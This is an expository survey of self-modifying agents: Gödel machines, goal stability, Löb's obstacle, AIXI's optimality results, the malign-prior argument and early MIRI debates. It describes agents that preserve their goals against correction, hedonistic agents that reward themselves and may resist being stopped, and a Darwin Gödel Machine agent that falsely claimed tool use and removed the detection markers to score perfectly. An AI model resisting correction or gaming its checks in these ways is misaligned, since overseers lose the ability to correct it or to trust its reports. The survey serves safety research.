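The utility function is part of the code, so the machine can rewrite it too. People often asked Schmidhuber whether the machine might switch to a "bogus" utility function that gives large rewards for nothing. He replied that it couldn't, because it would first have to prove that the switch was useful according to its present utility function. Suppose its goal is to settle Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, as quickly as possible. A bogus function could give it a perfect score for doing nothing, but its present function would give that future a score of zero because the machine would never settle the conjecture.

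In 2008, Steve Omohundro made the same argument about intelligent agents in general. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future self has the same goal, so it has a reason to protect that goal from change. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) examined when this is true of agents like AIXI. In their model, every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other chooses the utility function or policy that the agent will use in the next cycle. The agent can make any change to itself at any time.

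They found that the answer depends on how the agent calculates the value of an action. One way is

$$Q_t(h,a) = E\left[\,u_t(h,a,e) + \gamma\, V_t^{\pi'}(h,a,e)\right]$$

where $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is the action, $e$ is the percept that follows and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent scores the whole future with $u_t$, its utility function at the time of the decision, and it predicts its future behaviour from $\pi'$, the policy that the action would install. Everitt and colleagues call this agent realistic. An ignorant agent also uses $u_t$, but assumes that it will keep its old policy whatever it does to itself. A hedonistic agent scores each future cycle with whatever utility function it will have by then.

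Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that it wins 60% of its games if it tries, and 10% if it no longer cares. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights of all future games add up to 10. The win rates are invented, but the agents' choices follow from their definitions:

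| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove all three results in general. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to always give itself the perfect score. In the worst case, its only remaining goal is to survive and keep getting that score, and it might be hard to stop. An ignorant agent has no incentive to modify itself, but none to avoid it either, so it may damage itself by accident. One of their examples is a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its computer.

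A realistic agent may still modify itself, for example to run faster, but every policy it installs does as well as the original, as judged by the original utility function. The proof goes one cycle at a time. If the next policy would act worse after some possible percept, installing it has a lower value than keeping the current policy, so an agent that chooses the best action would not install it. The result covers only situations that the agent can reach by following its own policy. The new policy may act badly in other situations, but they never arise. Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that modifies itself only if it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues removed that condition, so their agent is safe however it breaks ties.

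AIXI behaves most like the ignorant agent, because its model of the world cannot represent an action that changes the agent. The Gödel machine is closer to the realistic agent, because its target theorem is about what will actually happen on its hardware after the switch, and the machine scores the result with its present utility function.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already used an equivalent of the realistic calculation in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011). In their Simpleton Gambit, the environment offers an agent generous reward for turning itself into a program that always takes the same action. An agent whose goal is reward has good reason to accept. It keeps its goal in Everitt and colleagues' sense, because the simple program collects more reward, but it gives up its intelligence, as Schmidhuber's machine can. Their companion paper, *Delusion, Survival,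 and Intelligent Agents* (2011), goes further by letting the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. Such an agent can die and has to consider what others might do to its program.

Everitt and colleagues call their positive result "nearly tautological", because a realistic agent maximises its original utility function and so does well by it. They also assume that the agent knows exactly what each self-modification would do. The chess agent could still tamper with the chess program to make it report a win every time, because that changes the agent's percepts but not its utility function.

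Goal stability is a drawback if the designers make a mistake in the utility function. A realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it, for the same reason that it refuses the bogus function. Such an agent is not "corrigible", the word AI safety researchers use for an agent that accepts correction. An agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want has a similar problem, because it would prefer to stop learning and keep its current function.

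### Löb's theorem

The agents in these theorems can calculate what their future selves will do, but a Gödel machine has to prove it. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this difficult when the machine's successor also relies on proofs.

Let $T$ be a formal proof system that includes arithmetic, and write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement that $T$ has a proof of the sentence $\varphi$. Löb's theorem is:

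$$\text{If } T \text{ proves } \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

The sentence $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ means "if $T$ can prove $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true". Anyone who trusts $T$ would accept this for every $\varphi$, but $T$ can prove it only for those $\varphi$ that $T$ can already prove.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent:

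1. Suppose that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. Make a new system, $T'$, by adding "not $\varphi$" to the axioms of $T$.
2. In $T'$, $\varphi$ is false, so it follows that $T$ has no proof of $\varphi$.
3. If $T'$ were inconsistent, "not $\varphi$" would lead to a contradiction in $T$, and that would be a proof of $\varphi$ in $T$. There is no such proof, so $T'$ is consistent.
4. Steps 2 and 3 can both take place inside $T'$, which therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, $T'$ is inconsistent.
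5. So "not $\varphi$" does lead to a contradiction in $T$, and $T$ proves $\varphi$.

### Why a machine can't approve its own twin

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied this to machines that build their successors. They called agents "tiling" if they approve building very similar agents, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. A self-improving AI with a stable goal would have to tile. They found that the most straightforward design does not, and called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

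*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simplified Gödel machine with a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component called the suggester, which the designers don't fully trust. The suggester proposes an action along with a proof in $T$ that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the fallback.

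Now suppose that the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a successor of the same design, which uses the same system $T$ and has a fallback at least as good as the old one. A person can easily see that this is safe. To approve it, the agent needs a formal version of the person's reasoning:

1. The successor's fallback is at least as good as the present fallback.
2. The successor will take either its fallback or some action $a$ for which $T$ has a proof that $a$ is at least as good as the successor's fallback.
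3. If $T$ has a proof that $a$ is at least as good, then $a$ is at least as good.
4. Therefore the successor will do at least as well as the present fallback.

The first line is an assumption about the successor's fallback, and the agent can get the second by reading the successor's code. The third has the form $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this line for a given action only if $T$ can prove that the action is at least as good as the fallback. The agent doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it needs the third line for every action, which means $T$ must prove that no available action is worse than the fallback. That is false in any normal situation, so the agent can't approve the successor.

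The agent could avoid the third line by working out in advance what the successor will do in every situation. But then it would have to do all the successor's thinking, which would leave little point in building one. This approach becomes less practical as the successor becomes more intelligent. Fallenstein and Soares treat reliable reasoning about smarter future versions as a separate research problem in *Vingean Reflection*.

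The obstacle is serious because it prevents the machine from justifying one of the most ordinary changes, replacing itself with a slightly better machine that has the same goal and checks its actions in the same way. Missing some improvements for lack of proof would be tolerable if they were exotic.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Schmidhuber's own design has the same problem and a further one. A Gödel machine stays as it is unless it can prove that a rewrite is strictly better, but it can't prove that its axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might later "prove" that any program is useful, including, by luck, the best possible one. Since the machine can't rule this out, Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it can't prove any action strictly better than staying as it is.

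That conclusion seems too broad. In Schmidhuber's lever example, a machine that starts pressing now gets the maximum reward in every remaining cycle. Any delay loses at least one reward, even if the machine later finds the best possible program, so there is a proof that starting now is better, and it doesn't depend on the consistency of the axioms. The obstacle is more serious when a rewrite is good but not the best possible. Schmidhuber's example of a faster proof searcher may be such a case. The faster machine would rewrite itself because of proofs that the old one never had time to find, and the old machine can't show that those rewrites would be improvements.

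Schmidhuber answered the worry that later rewrites might be destructive by saying that the machine makes its first rewrite only if it has a proof that the change is useful, taking all later changes into account. This correctly describes the target theorem, but Fallenstein and Soares object that the machine will usually be unable to find such a proof. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. A human reader can assume this too, but the machine can't prove it. This obstacle can prevent self-improvement, but it doesn't put the machine's goal at risk, since a machine that can't approve a successor keeps its present code.

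### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy is to add an axiom that whatever $T$ proves is true. But the successor can use the enlarged system only if that system also has an axiom that whatever it proves itself is true, and a system with such an axiom is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate what can go wrong in an example they call the procrastination paradox. An agent's goal is that someone presses a button at some time. In each cycle, it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting still achieves the goal. The same reasoning applies in every cycle, so the agent never presses the button.

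An agent that uses only the standard axioms of set theory can't complete this argument, because it can't prove that its future self's proofs are reliable. It therefore takes its fallback action and presses the button. The Löbian obstacle prevents a mistake here, and any way around the obstacle has to avoid reintroducing that mistake.

One solution is for each agent to use a stronger system than its successor. Let $T_0$ be standard set theory, let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus axioms that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$. After seven rewrites the agent is down to $T_0$ and can't justify another in this way. Starting with a larger number allows more rewrites, but still only a finite number. Yudkowsky compared this loss of strength to the shortening of a telomere, the end of a chromosome, each time a cell divides.

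Benja Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of systems in which each trusts the next, but only about statements of the form "for every number $n$, some property holds", where a program can check each case. An example is "for every number $n$, the AI does not destroy the world in the first $n$ steps". Comparisons of total utility can also have this form if the agent discounts the future. Discounting puts a known limit on how much the steps after any given point can add, so a comparison between two infinite totals can be restated as infinitely many comparisons between finite sums. This requires the utilities and discount factors to be computable fractions, and the agent still can't trust its successors about more complicated statements. Fallenstein and Soares consider this the more promising result, but they think a fully satisfying solution is still an open problem.

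Others have tried replacing proof with probability. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász designed a system that assigns probabilities to logical sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. It can know these probabilities to within any margin of error, but not exactly. This small uncertainty avoids the contradictions that arise when a system knows exactly which of its own sentences are true. Fallenstein later showed that the system is still subject to the procrastination paradox, in almost the same form as the systems based on proof.

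Stuart Armstrong pointed out, also in 2013, that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent could be 99% confident in its successor's judgement without a proof that it is sound. This removes the obstacle but doesn't show that the agent would approve a similar successor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* also looks for conditions under which such agents tile, and warns that its proof may have serious problems. Even if this work succeeds, the agent will only expect its successor to do well, without the certainty that made the Gödel machine attractive.

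Ben Goertzel had proposed a different way to keep goals stable in 2010 with GOLEM, a framework meant to combine "goal preservation and radical self-improvement". GOLEM can surround many kinds of AI program. It searches for new programs to run, predicts what would happen if it ran them, and scores the predicted futures with a goal evaluator. The parts that search and predict can improve, while the evaluator stays fixed. GOLEM needs no proof that a successor is trustworthy, so Löb's theorem is not a problem for it. But Goertzel's argument that it would keep its goal is informal and depends on the quality of the predictions. GOLEM also gives up the feature that distinguishes the Gödel machine from AIXItl, the ability to improve any part of its own software.

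### Replacing proofs with tests

Nobody has built a Gödel machine that makes substantial improvements to itself by proof. Since 2025, researchers have built programs named after it that test their rewrites instead. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes the best known of these. The system starts with one simple coding agent, which uses the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks agents from an archive and has them modify their own code. It then tests the new agents on programming tasks, adds those that still work to the archive, and discards the rest. Because the archive is varied, a mediocre agent can still become the ancestor of a very good one.

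The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model did not change, so the gains came from better tools and workflows built around it. Unlike Schmidhuber's machine, the system could not change the procedure that picks the parents and maintains the archive. Zhang and colleagues leave that to future work.

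Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments under human oversight. They warn that if the tests don't cover everything people want from an agent, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the agents worse in ways the scores don't show. Something like this happened in one experiment. Agents sometimes falsely claimed to have used a tool, for instance to run tests. The researchers asked the system to fix this, and used special markers in the agents' logs to detect the false claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone.

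The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which a group including Schmidhuber published later in 2025, chooses which agents to modify in a different way. Because the agent with the best score doesn't always have the best descendants, the system rates each agent by the scores of its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Similarly, in the target theorem, the value of a rewrite includes all the later rewrites it makes possible. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the group proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this rating could imitate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system estimates the rating from the descendants tested so far. The group reported that it scored higher than earlier self-improving coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, with less computing time. One of its agents also matched the best human-designed agents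 on a smaller version of SWE-bench.

Later systems of this kind include *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026). Some, such as Hyperagents, also let the agent edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

A Gödel machine with true axioms makes a rewrite only if it raises the machine's expected utility over the rest of its life, taking all later rewrites into account. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an outside procedure keeps each new agent in an archive or discards it based on its test performance, which shows only how well the agent did on a limited number of tasks. The argument for goal stability does not apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine, because it depends on the machine using its present utility function to judge the whole future that a rewrite would bring about. An agent with a different goal would stay in the archive as long as it performed well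 on the tests.

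## What the optimality theorems prove

Hutter expected AIXI to be the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, and he and others have since made this idea precise in several ways. AIXI has the highest expected reward under its own prior, has the highest score on a formal measure of intelligence, and is Pareto optimal. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the first two results depend entirely on the choice of universal machine, and that every possible agent is Pareto optimal. In some restricted classes of environment, though, agents built the same way as AIXI learn to do as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start.

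In the results below, a policy's value is the discount-weighted average of its expected reward per cycle. It ranges from 0, meaning no reward in any cycle, to 1, meaning the maximum reward in every cycle.

### The highest score, by definition

No agent can have a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's own prior. This is true by definition, so by itself it doesn't show how well AIXI would do in any particular world.

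In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same quantity into a measure of intelligence, which they understood as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi}$$

where $w_\nu$ is the weight of environment $\nu$ in the universal prior and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the policy's value there. AIXI maximises exactly this sum, so it gets the top score. A computable policy can come as close to that score as you like, because discounting makes only the first so many cycles matter, and a program could hold AIXI's actions for those cycles in a lookup table.

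The weights depend on the universal machine, and Leike and Hutter show how much this can matter. In one environment, a particular first action brings a reward of 1 forever, and any other brings 0 forever. They construct a prior that gives this environment a weight of 0.999. Every policy then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. An AIXI that uses a different machine and starts with the wrong action has close to the lowest possible intelligence on this measure.

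### A prior that AIXI never questions

In that example someone rigged the measure and left AIXI alone, but it's also possible to rig AIXI through its prior. Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" makes AIXI stick to any computable policy they choose, however poor.

Suppose the policy is "always press button A". A punishing environment behaves just as the ordinary universal prior predicts while the agent presses A, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent presses anything else. The new prior gives this environment a weight of $1/2$ and the whole ordinary prior a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. It is still a universal prior because every computable environment keeps some weight.

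Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.01. The punishing environment then has a probability of 100/101 and the ordinary prior has 1/101. If A pays 0.05 per cycle and the agent has come to expect this, its options are:

| Action | Punishing environment (100/101) | Ordinary prior (1/101) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pressing A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Press B | 0 | At most 1 | At most 0.0099 |

AIXI presses A, even if B would in fact give a reward of 1 every time. It keeps pressing A as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so. Once its expected reward falls below that, it may try something else, since it would give up little by switching.

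More experience doesn't correct the mistake, because while the agent presses A, the punishing environment and the ordinary prior make identical predictions and their odds stay at 100 to 1. Only pressing B could distinguish them, and AIXI avoids B because the expected punishment is too great. If the task is to predict bits and the chosen policy gets every third one right, AIXI will also get a third of them right, which is worse than guessing at random. An AIXI that looks only one cycle ahead avoids this problem, because punishment in later cycles doesn't affect its choices.

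In Solomonoff's method of prediction, the data eventually correct for a bad choice of universal Turing machine. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may stay wrong forever about the actions it avoids, so the choice of machine can permanently affect its behaviour.

Leike and Hutter also conclude that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the ordinary intelligence measure. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a universal machine under which it scores almost as high as any policy can. For an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles, they construct a machine that scrambles the agent's first $m$ actions with $m$ random bits. Under the resulting prior, the agent's actions don't affect what it should expect, so every policy is optimal.

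Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but nobody has a good definition of a natural machine that would exclude them. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the ranking he wanted does not exist. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some reference machine, but someone would still have to choose the reference machine, and the rule excludes surprisingly little. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the reference machine's programs, and the translator in the other direction can be short if the policy is simple.

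In an ordinary programming language, a program for anything like the punishing environment is unlikely to be so short. But AIXI's definition doesn't exclude a dogmatic prior, and a milder bias against some course of action could last just as long.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the universal machine. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI has this property, but he described it as a necessary condition for an optimal agent and did not claim that it was sufficient. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates the gap with a car driven by AIXI, which starts out knowing nothing about roads. Nobody would want to ride in it, and Google's driving system would be much safer. AIXI is still Pareto optimal, because Google's system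 would do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

Leike and Hutter prove that the same defence works for any policy at all. Take a very bad policy and a challenger that is supposed to improve on it:

1. If the challenger does better in some environment, there must be a history after which the two policies take different actions.
2. Construct an environment that reproduces this history. If the agent then takes the bad policy's action, it gets a reward of 1 forever. If it takes any other action, it gets 0 forever.
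3. The bad policy does better than the challenger in this environment, so the challenger is not an improvement in every environment.

The new environment is computable even if the bad policy isn't, because a program only has to store one finite history and one action. The class of all computable environments therefore always contains one where the challenger does worse than the bad policy, so even a policy of pressing the same button forever is Pareto optimal, just as AIXI is.

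Hutter had also proved that AIXI meets a more demanding standard, balanced Pareto optimality, which weighs a policy's gains in some environments against its losses in others, with each environment weighted by the universal prior. A policy meets this standard exactly when it has the highest Legg-Hutter score, so the standard depends on the choice of machine in the same way.

### Doing as well as possible in the end

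In 2002 Hutter proved another kind of result, about long-run performance. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if its value approaches the best possible value in every one of them. If any policy is self-optimising for a class, then an agent that maximises expected reward under a weighted mixture of that class is too, and its designers don't need to know the other policy.

The theorem covers, for example, ergodic Markov decision processes, provided the agent looks further and further ahead as it ages. In these environments the current state contains all the relevant information, and the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake.

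The class of all computable environments has no self-optimising policy. For example, the class includes two worlds with two doors each. In one, the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to 0 forever, and in the other the doors are reversed. The agent must choose before it has any evidence, so either choice gives it the worst possible result in one of the worlds. Hutter's theorem therefore doesn't apply to AIXI with its full universal prior.

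Tor Lattimore and Hutter proposed a weaker standard, asymptotic optimality, in 2011. It compares the agent with the best any policy could do from the agent's current position, so an agent that has walked through the wrong door counts as optimal from then on. The strong version requires the gap between the agent's value and the best available value to shrink to zero in every computable environment, with probability 1. The weak version requires only that the average of the gap over time shrinks to zero. Suppose one button gives a reward with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3. A strongly optimal agent's chance of pressing the worse button must shrink to zero, while a weakly optimal agent can keep returning to it as long as those presses become a vanishing share of the total.

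Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI fails even the weak version, because it may stop exploring. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) illustrate this with a simplified AIXI that has two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The first action always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives a reward of 0 until some unknown cycle, and 1 every time after that. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the possibility that the second action never gives a reward, and 1/4 to the possibility that it gives a reward from the start.

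In the first cycle, one attempt at the second action raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875, so it should explore. Suppose it tries again in cycle 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the second action will ever give a reward is now 1/103. Another attempt would have a value of at most about 0.455, so the agent permanently chooses the reward of 1/2 and will never find out if the second action starts giving rewards in cycle 101.

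Other agents meet the standard by exploring more. Thompson sampling, which is weakly optimal, picks an environment at random according to the agent's current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. BayesExp, also weakly optimal, explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which it lowers over time. Leike and Hutter listed the strong version of the standard as impossible in 2015, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that achieves it with a bounded horizon. The paper leaves open whether an agent with an unbounded horizon could do the same.

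### The cost of trying everything

Cohen and colleagues then studied asymptotically optimal agents in a dangerous world and found that such agents must try everything over and over, including whatever might destroy them.

The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever. Suppose that a strongly optimal agent has jumped off a particular cliff 10 times and will never jump again, though it keeps passing the cliff. There is a computable environment that is identical to the real one until the 11th jump, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent would have the same experience in both environments, so it would never make the 11th jump in either and would miss that reward. It would then not be optimal in every computable environment, as a strongly optimal agent must be. So it must jump an 11th time, and the same argument applies after any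 number of jumps. It also applies to any computable sequence of actions in any recognisable situation that keeps coming up.

If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, an agent that keeps making attempts will eventually be destroyed. With a chance of 1 in 1,000, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts, and less than 1 in 20,000 of surviving 10,000. It can escape this only if the opportunities stop. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, since anyone with ordinary freedom of action in the real world has the means to destroy themselves. They compare its situation to that of a patient in a psychiatric hospital that doesn't allow pens. The result is nearly the same for weakly optimal agents, but rare opportunities for destruction may remain.

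"Incapacitated" can be too strong a word, since a chess program that has no move that destroys it is not missing anything, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem also sets no time limit, so an agent might work well for a very long time before it is destroyed or incapacitated. But the theorem covers any event that the agent's history could reveal, not only the agent's own destruction. If the agent repeatedly has the means to cause a disaster for the people around it, and its history would show that the disaster had happened, it will eventually cause that disaster.

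Cohen and colleagues think AIXI's failure to keep exploring looks reasonable in this light. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. An agent guaranteed to eventually succeed in every computable environment must take such possibilities seriously forever. An agent can avoid this by ruling out some environments in advance or, as Cohen and colleagues propose, by leaving exploration to a mentor.

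### Hypotheses that contain agents

The dogmatic prior requires someone to choose a strange universal machine. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior might be misleading even with an ordinary machine, because some of its simplest hypotheses contain intelligent beings who want to manipulate whoever uses the prior. AI safety researchers call this the malign prior argument.

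Because the universal prior ignores running time, a very short program can simulate an entire universe for as long as it takes life to evolve. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu roughly estimates the length of such a program using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. People have written the game in as little as 6 bytes. After adding a starting pattern that might lead to intelligent life and a rule for reading some cells as output, Xu estimates a total of about 16 bytes, and allows for anything from 10 to 1,000. An agent might have a million bytes of data by the time it makes an important decision, so specifying such a universe takes few bytes by comparison.

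The argument then goes as follows:

1. The inhabitants discover that their physics is simple. They infer that their universe is a hypothesis in the universal prior, and that other civilisations may use that prior to make decisions.
2. They work out which parts of their universe a short program would be likely to read as output, and take control of them.
3. They simulate other worlds, including ours, and write accurate predictions of our data into those places. Their program therefore keeps its weight as the data come in.
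4. When an important decision depends on the prediction, they change it to suit their own goals.

The manipulators need their program to have as much weight as the honest hypothesis, which simulates our universe and reads the data from our camera. The honest program can describe physics in few bits, but it needs many more to pick out one camera on one planet. The manipulators can save some of these bits by concentrating on the data that matter to them. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes would use a version of the prior that favours the manipulators, and that one decision in a thousand would be important enough to influence. If these guesses are right, ignoring all other universes and decisions would gain the manipulators a factor of between a billion and a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits.

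Solomonoff's error bound offers only limited protection because it restricts the number of serious errors but not when they happen, and a single error at the right moment could be enough. AIXI would be especially vulnerable because its hypotheses also predict rewards. Manipulators could predict a reward of zero for every action except the one they wanted. If AIXI obeyed, it would never test the threat, just as it never tests the punishing environment.

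Xu argues that a program whose predictions are accurate at first and deliberately false later need not be longer than one whose predictions are always accurate. The program contains only the laws of a simple universe, and the inhabitants of that universe come up with the deception. Civilisations with different goals might not cancel each other out if the simplest one has most of the weight, or if they agree to take turns.

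Michael Cohen, who co-wrote the exploration result, doubts that the inhabitants could find the output. In *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, he points out that the instructions for writing output have no effect on anything inside the simulated universe, so its inhabitants can't observe them. If there are 80 such instructions with three options each, there are $3^{80}$ possibilities, or about $10^{38}$, and intelligence doesn't help anyone guess among them. Christiano answers that most of these possibilities produce garbage, and that the inhabitants can ignore those and prepare for many of the others at once, perhaps by building enormous structures or controlling the highest-energy events in their universe. The honest hypothesis also needs a very particular output rule, one that happens to read our camera, and Christiano thinks such a rule is much less likely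 than one that reads something a civilisation controls on purpose. Cohen was not persuaded, and the disagreement depends on numbers that neither of them can calculate.

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different difficulty in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* The manipulators live in a computable universe, so they can't compute the universal prior, yet they have to understand it well enough to control it. A commenter replied that gaps of this kind are normal, because some ways of solving a problem are far more efficient than others. The reply is fair but doesn't show that an efficient method exists for this problem.

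Cole Wyeth was sceptical at first, because he thought that if the universal prior gives a simulation significant weight, perhaps we should too. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains why he now sees a real flaw for manipulators to exploit. Solomonoff's method does not assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. It does not favour a robot's camera over the inside of a star as the source of its data, so it needs extra bits to encode a fact that we take for granted. Manipulators who only care about decision makers need almost no extra bits for that fact.

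Wyeth still doubts that the attack would work. The other universe would have to be simple and produce life fairly quickly, and its inhabitants would need enormous computing power and a strong interest in influencing worlds they can never visit. Their hypothesis also loses weight each time an important moment passes without interference. He guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. That seems about right given the evidence, since every estimate in the argument is a guess and no one has turned it into a theorem. David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the worry doesn't depend on Solomonoff's prior. If so, a better prior might not remove it.

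### What this means for the goal

The theorems in this section still hold if someone replaces every reward $r$ with $1 - r$, so that the agent gets the most reward for whatever its trainers like least. This is because the class of computable environments contains the reversed version of every environment in it. We therefore can't tell from an agent's optimality whether its goal is good. The Gödel machine's theorem doesn't show this either.

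The theorems also prove less about AIXI's ability than Hutter first hoped. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no optimality property that is both objective and nontrivial, and that it is a theory of intelligence relative to a choice of universal machine. They add that it may still serve as a gold standard. With a sensible machine, AIXI could be extremely capable, so a safety plan that relied on its having a dogmatic prior would be reckless. But anyone who claims that AIXI would certainly discover a particular harmful plan, or certainly avoid a particular accident, has to specify which universal machine it uses.

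## The argument for making an idealised agent friendly first

An agent's optimality gives no assurance about its goal, so anyone who wants a friendly AIXI has to supply the friendly goal separately. Since nobody can build AIXI, it may seem odd to try. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), nevertheless thought this was a good place to start. They gave their reasons piecemeal from 2003 onwards, and these amount to four premises:

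1. Hutter defined AIXI completely, so people can work out what it would do, and its defenders can't appeal to features that someone will add later.
2. AIXI is as competent as an agent can be, so if it does something terrible, the fault lies in its goal.
3. People who can't state a safe goal for an agent with unlimited computing power can't state one for an agent with less.
4. What they learn from the ideal agent also applies to agents that someone can build.

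If all four are true, AI researchers should be able to explain how they would make AIXI friendly before they build anything very powerful.

### An acid test for intuitions

Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel argued about this in 2003 on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle any kind of task. Goertzel, who was building an AGI system called Novamente, wasn't convinced that he needed a systematic theory of AI morality, or that anyone yet knew enough to produce one.

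Yudkowsky complained that people with informal plans could always escape criticism. When he tried to explain to Bill Hibbard why rewards alone would not make an AI friendly, Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had overlooked the algorithm for temporal credit assignment, which works out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward. A reply like that is hard to refute when nobody has said exactly what the algorithm does. Yudkowsky called AIXI an "acid test" because it has a complete definition, so if someone intuitively approved of it, he could demonstrate that their intuition was wrong.

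Yudkowsky offered Goertzel a challenge in which he would try to show that Goertzel's strategy for raising a moral AI would wipe out humanity if applied to AIXI. If Yudkowsky succeeded and Goertzel had not seen the problem, Goertzel should count it as a "practice loss" and accept that he wasn't ready to build a machine more intelligent than people, though he could carry on with Novamente in the meantime. Yudkowsky said he had one practice loss himself. He had also described a game that he thought AIXItl would lose against its own clone.

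Goertzel replied that he was typing at 90 words a minute between more urgent tasks and had not thought very hard about AIXI. He said that what he noticed about it in a few spare moments was a poor guide to what his team would notice about Novamente, which they understood far better. Yudkowsky thought AIXI was so simple that anyone who knew how to program some behaviour should be able to see whether AIXI had it. He concluded that someone who couldn't find the danger in AIXI didn't know how to build safety into Novamente.

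Goertzel had a point, since someone who knows one AI design well may miss a flaw in another that he has only looked at briefly. But he hadn't given a reason to expect Novamente to be safe.

Three years later, Yudkowsky was in a similar argument with Hibbard. In 2001 Hibbard had proposed machines that learn to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and treat that happiness as their reward. Yudkowsky suggested in a draft book chapter that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard protested that he had never proposed the kind of neural network Yudkowsky criticised. In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to Hibbard, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that Hibbard had not presented any algorithm without the problem. Yudkowsky thought Hutter's AIXI was the only AI proposal rigorous enough to prevent its author from dodging criticism in this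 way. He would have liked to use it as the example in his chapter, but it would have taken too much space to introduce, and in his experience most AI academics had trouble understanding it.

Hibbard still objected that Yudkowsky was relying on specific examples and had not demonstrated a general problem. Yudkowsky quoted this objection in another email six days later. A worked-out argument about AIXI might have answered Hibbard's objection.

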